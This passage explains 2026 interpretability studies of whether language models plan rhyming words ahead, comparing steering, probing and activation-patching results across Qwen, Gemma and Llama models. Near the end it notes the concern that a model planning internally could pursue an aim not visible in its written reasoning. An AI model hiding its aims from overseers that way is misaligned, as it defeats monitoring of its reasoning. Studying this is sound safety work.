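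These tasks require looking only one word ahead. In a test with couplets, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, against its normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so it met the first condition. But the words it wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The model seems to start the second line with little preparation, then retrieve the rhyme from the first line near the end. There were a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the phrase "in the night".

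In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 models, and came to a very different conclusion. They call implicit planning universal, though weaker in small models. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the average activity for first lines ending in "-ight", subtracted the average for "-ing", and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. This worked in every model when they did it at the last word of the first line. In one example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

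To measure preparation, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the remaining words lead towards the rhyme, the model should produce it more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. All the models did so. When the rhyme had been changed, they produced the new one about as often as they produced the original in unchanged lines.

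Much of the disagreement between the two tests of preparation may come from how they treated the first line. Hanna and Ameisen left it in place, so the model could always find the rhyme there, which may have hidden a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed it, so even a small contribution from those words would show. However, their intervention changed the activity at the last word of the first line, which is much like replacing the word itself. A model that looked back at this word before writing each token would pass both of their tests without having selected an ending in advance. They have good evidence that the words of the second line lean towards a rhyme sound, but not that the model selected a particular word in advance, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

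Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where the rhyme information is when the model uses it. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. In ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at one token and layer with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing it at the line break produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. This had almost no effect in the other models, where replacing the activity at the last word of the first line worked well. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it from there.

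The 63% comes from only five pairs of couplets, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also found five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. When they changed only what these heads carried between those positions, the model still produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. But they measured only the rhyme, not the words leading up to it, so their result is evidence only of forward planning.

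Size alone can't explain where a model stores the rhyme, since Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did not use the line break and Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model did. Maar and colleagues could also change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in the even smaller Gemma2 9B. The evidence that planning improves with size is stronger within a single family, as in the Qwen-3 tests, though Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in those models. None of these studies covers the most capable models of 2026. Hanna and Ameisen recommend monitoring this ability as models grow, because a model that plans internally could pursue an aim that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

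Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan backwards. In training, a model predicts each token of a text that already exists. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still go on to predict "accountant". A model that learns by reinforcement from its own writing has to continue from whatever it wrote, so this kind of training may encourage preparation more. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this. Maar and colleagues found that models with further training to follow instructions scored higher on planning than the basic versions, but these models also rhymed more often, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement.
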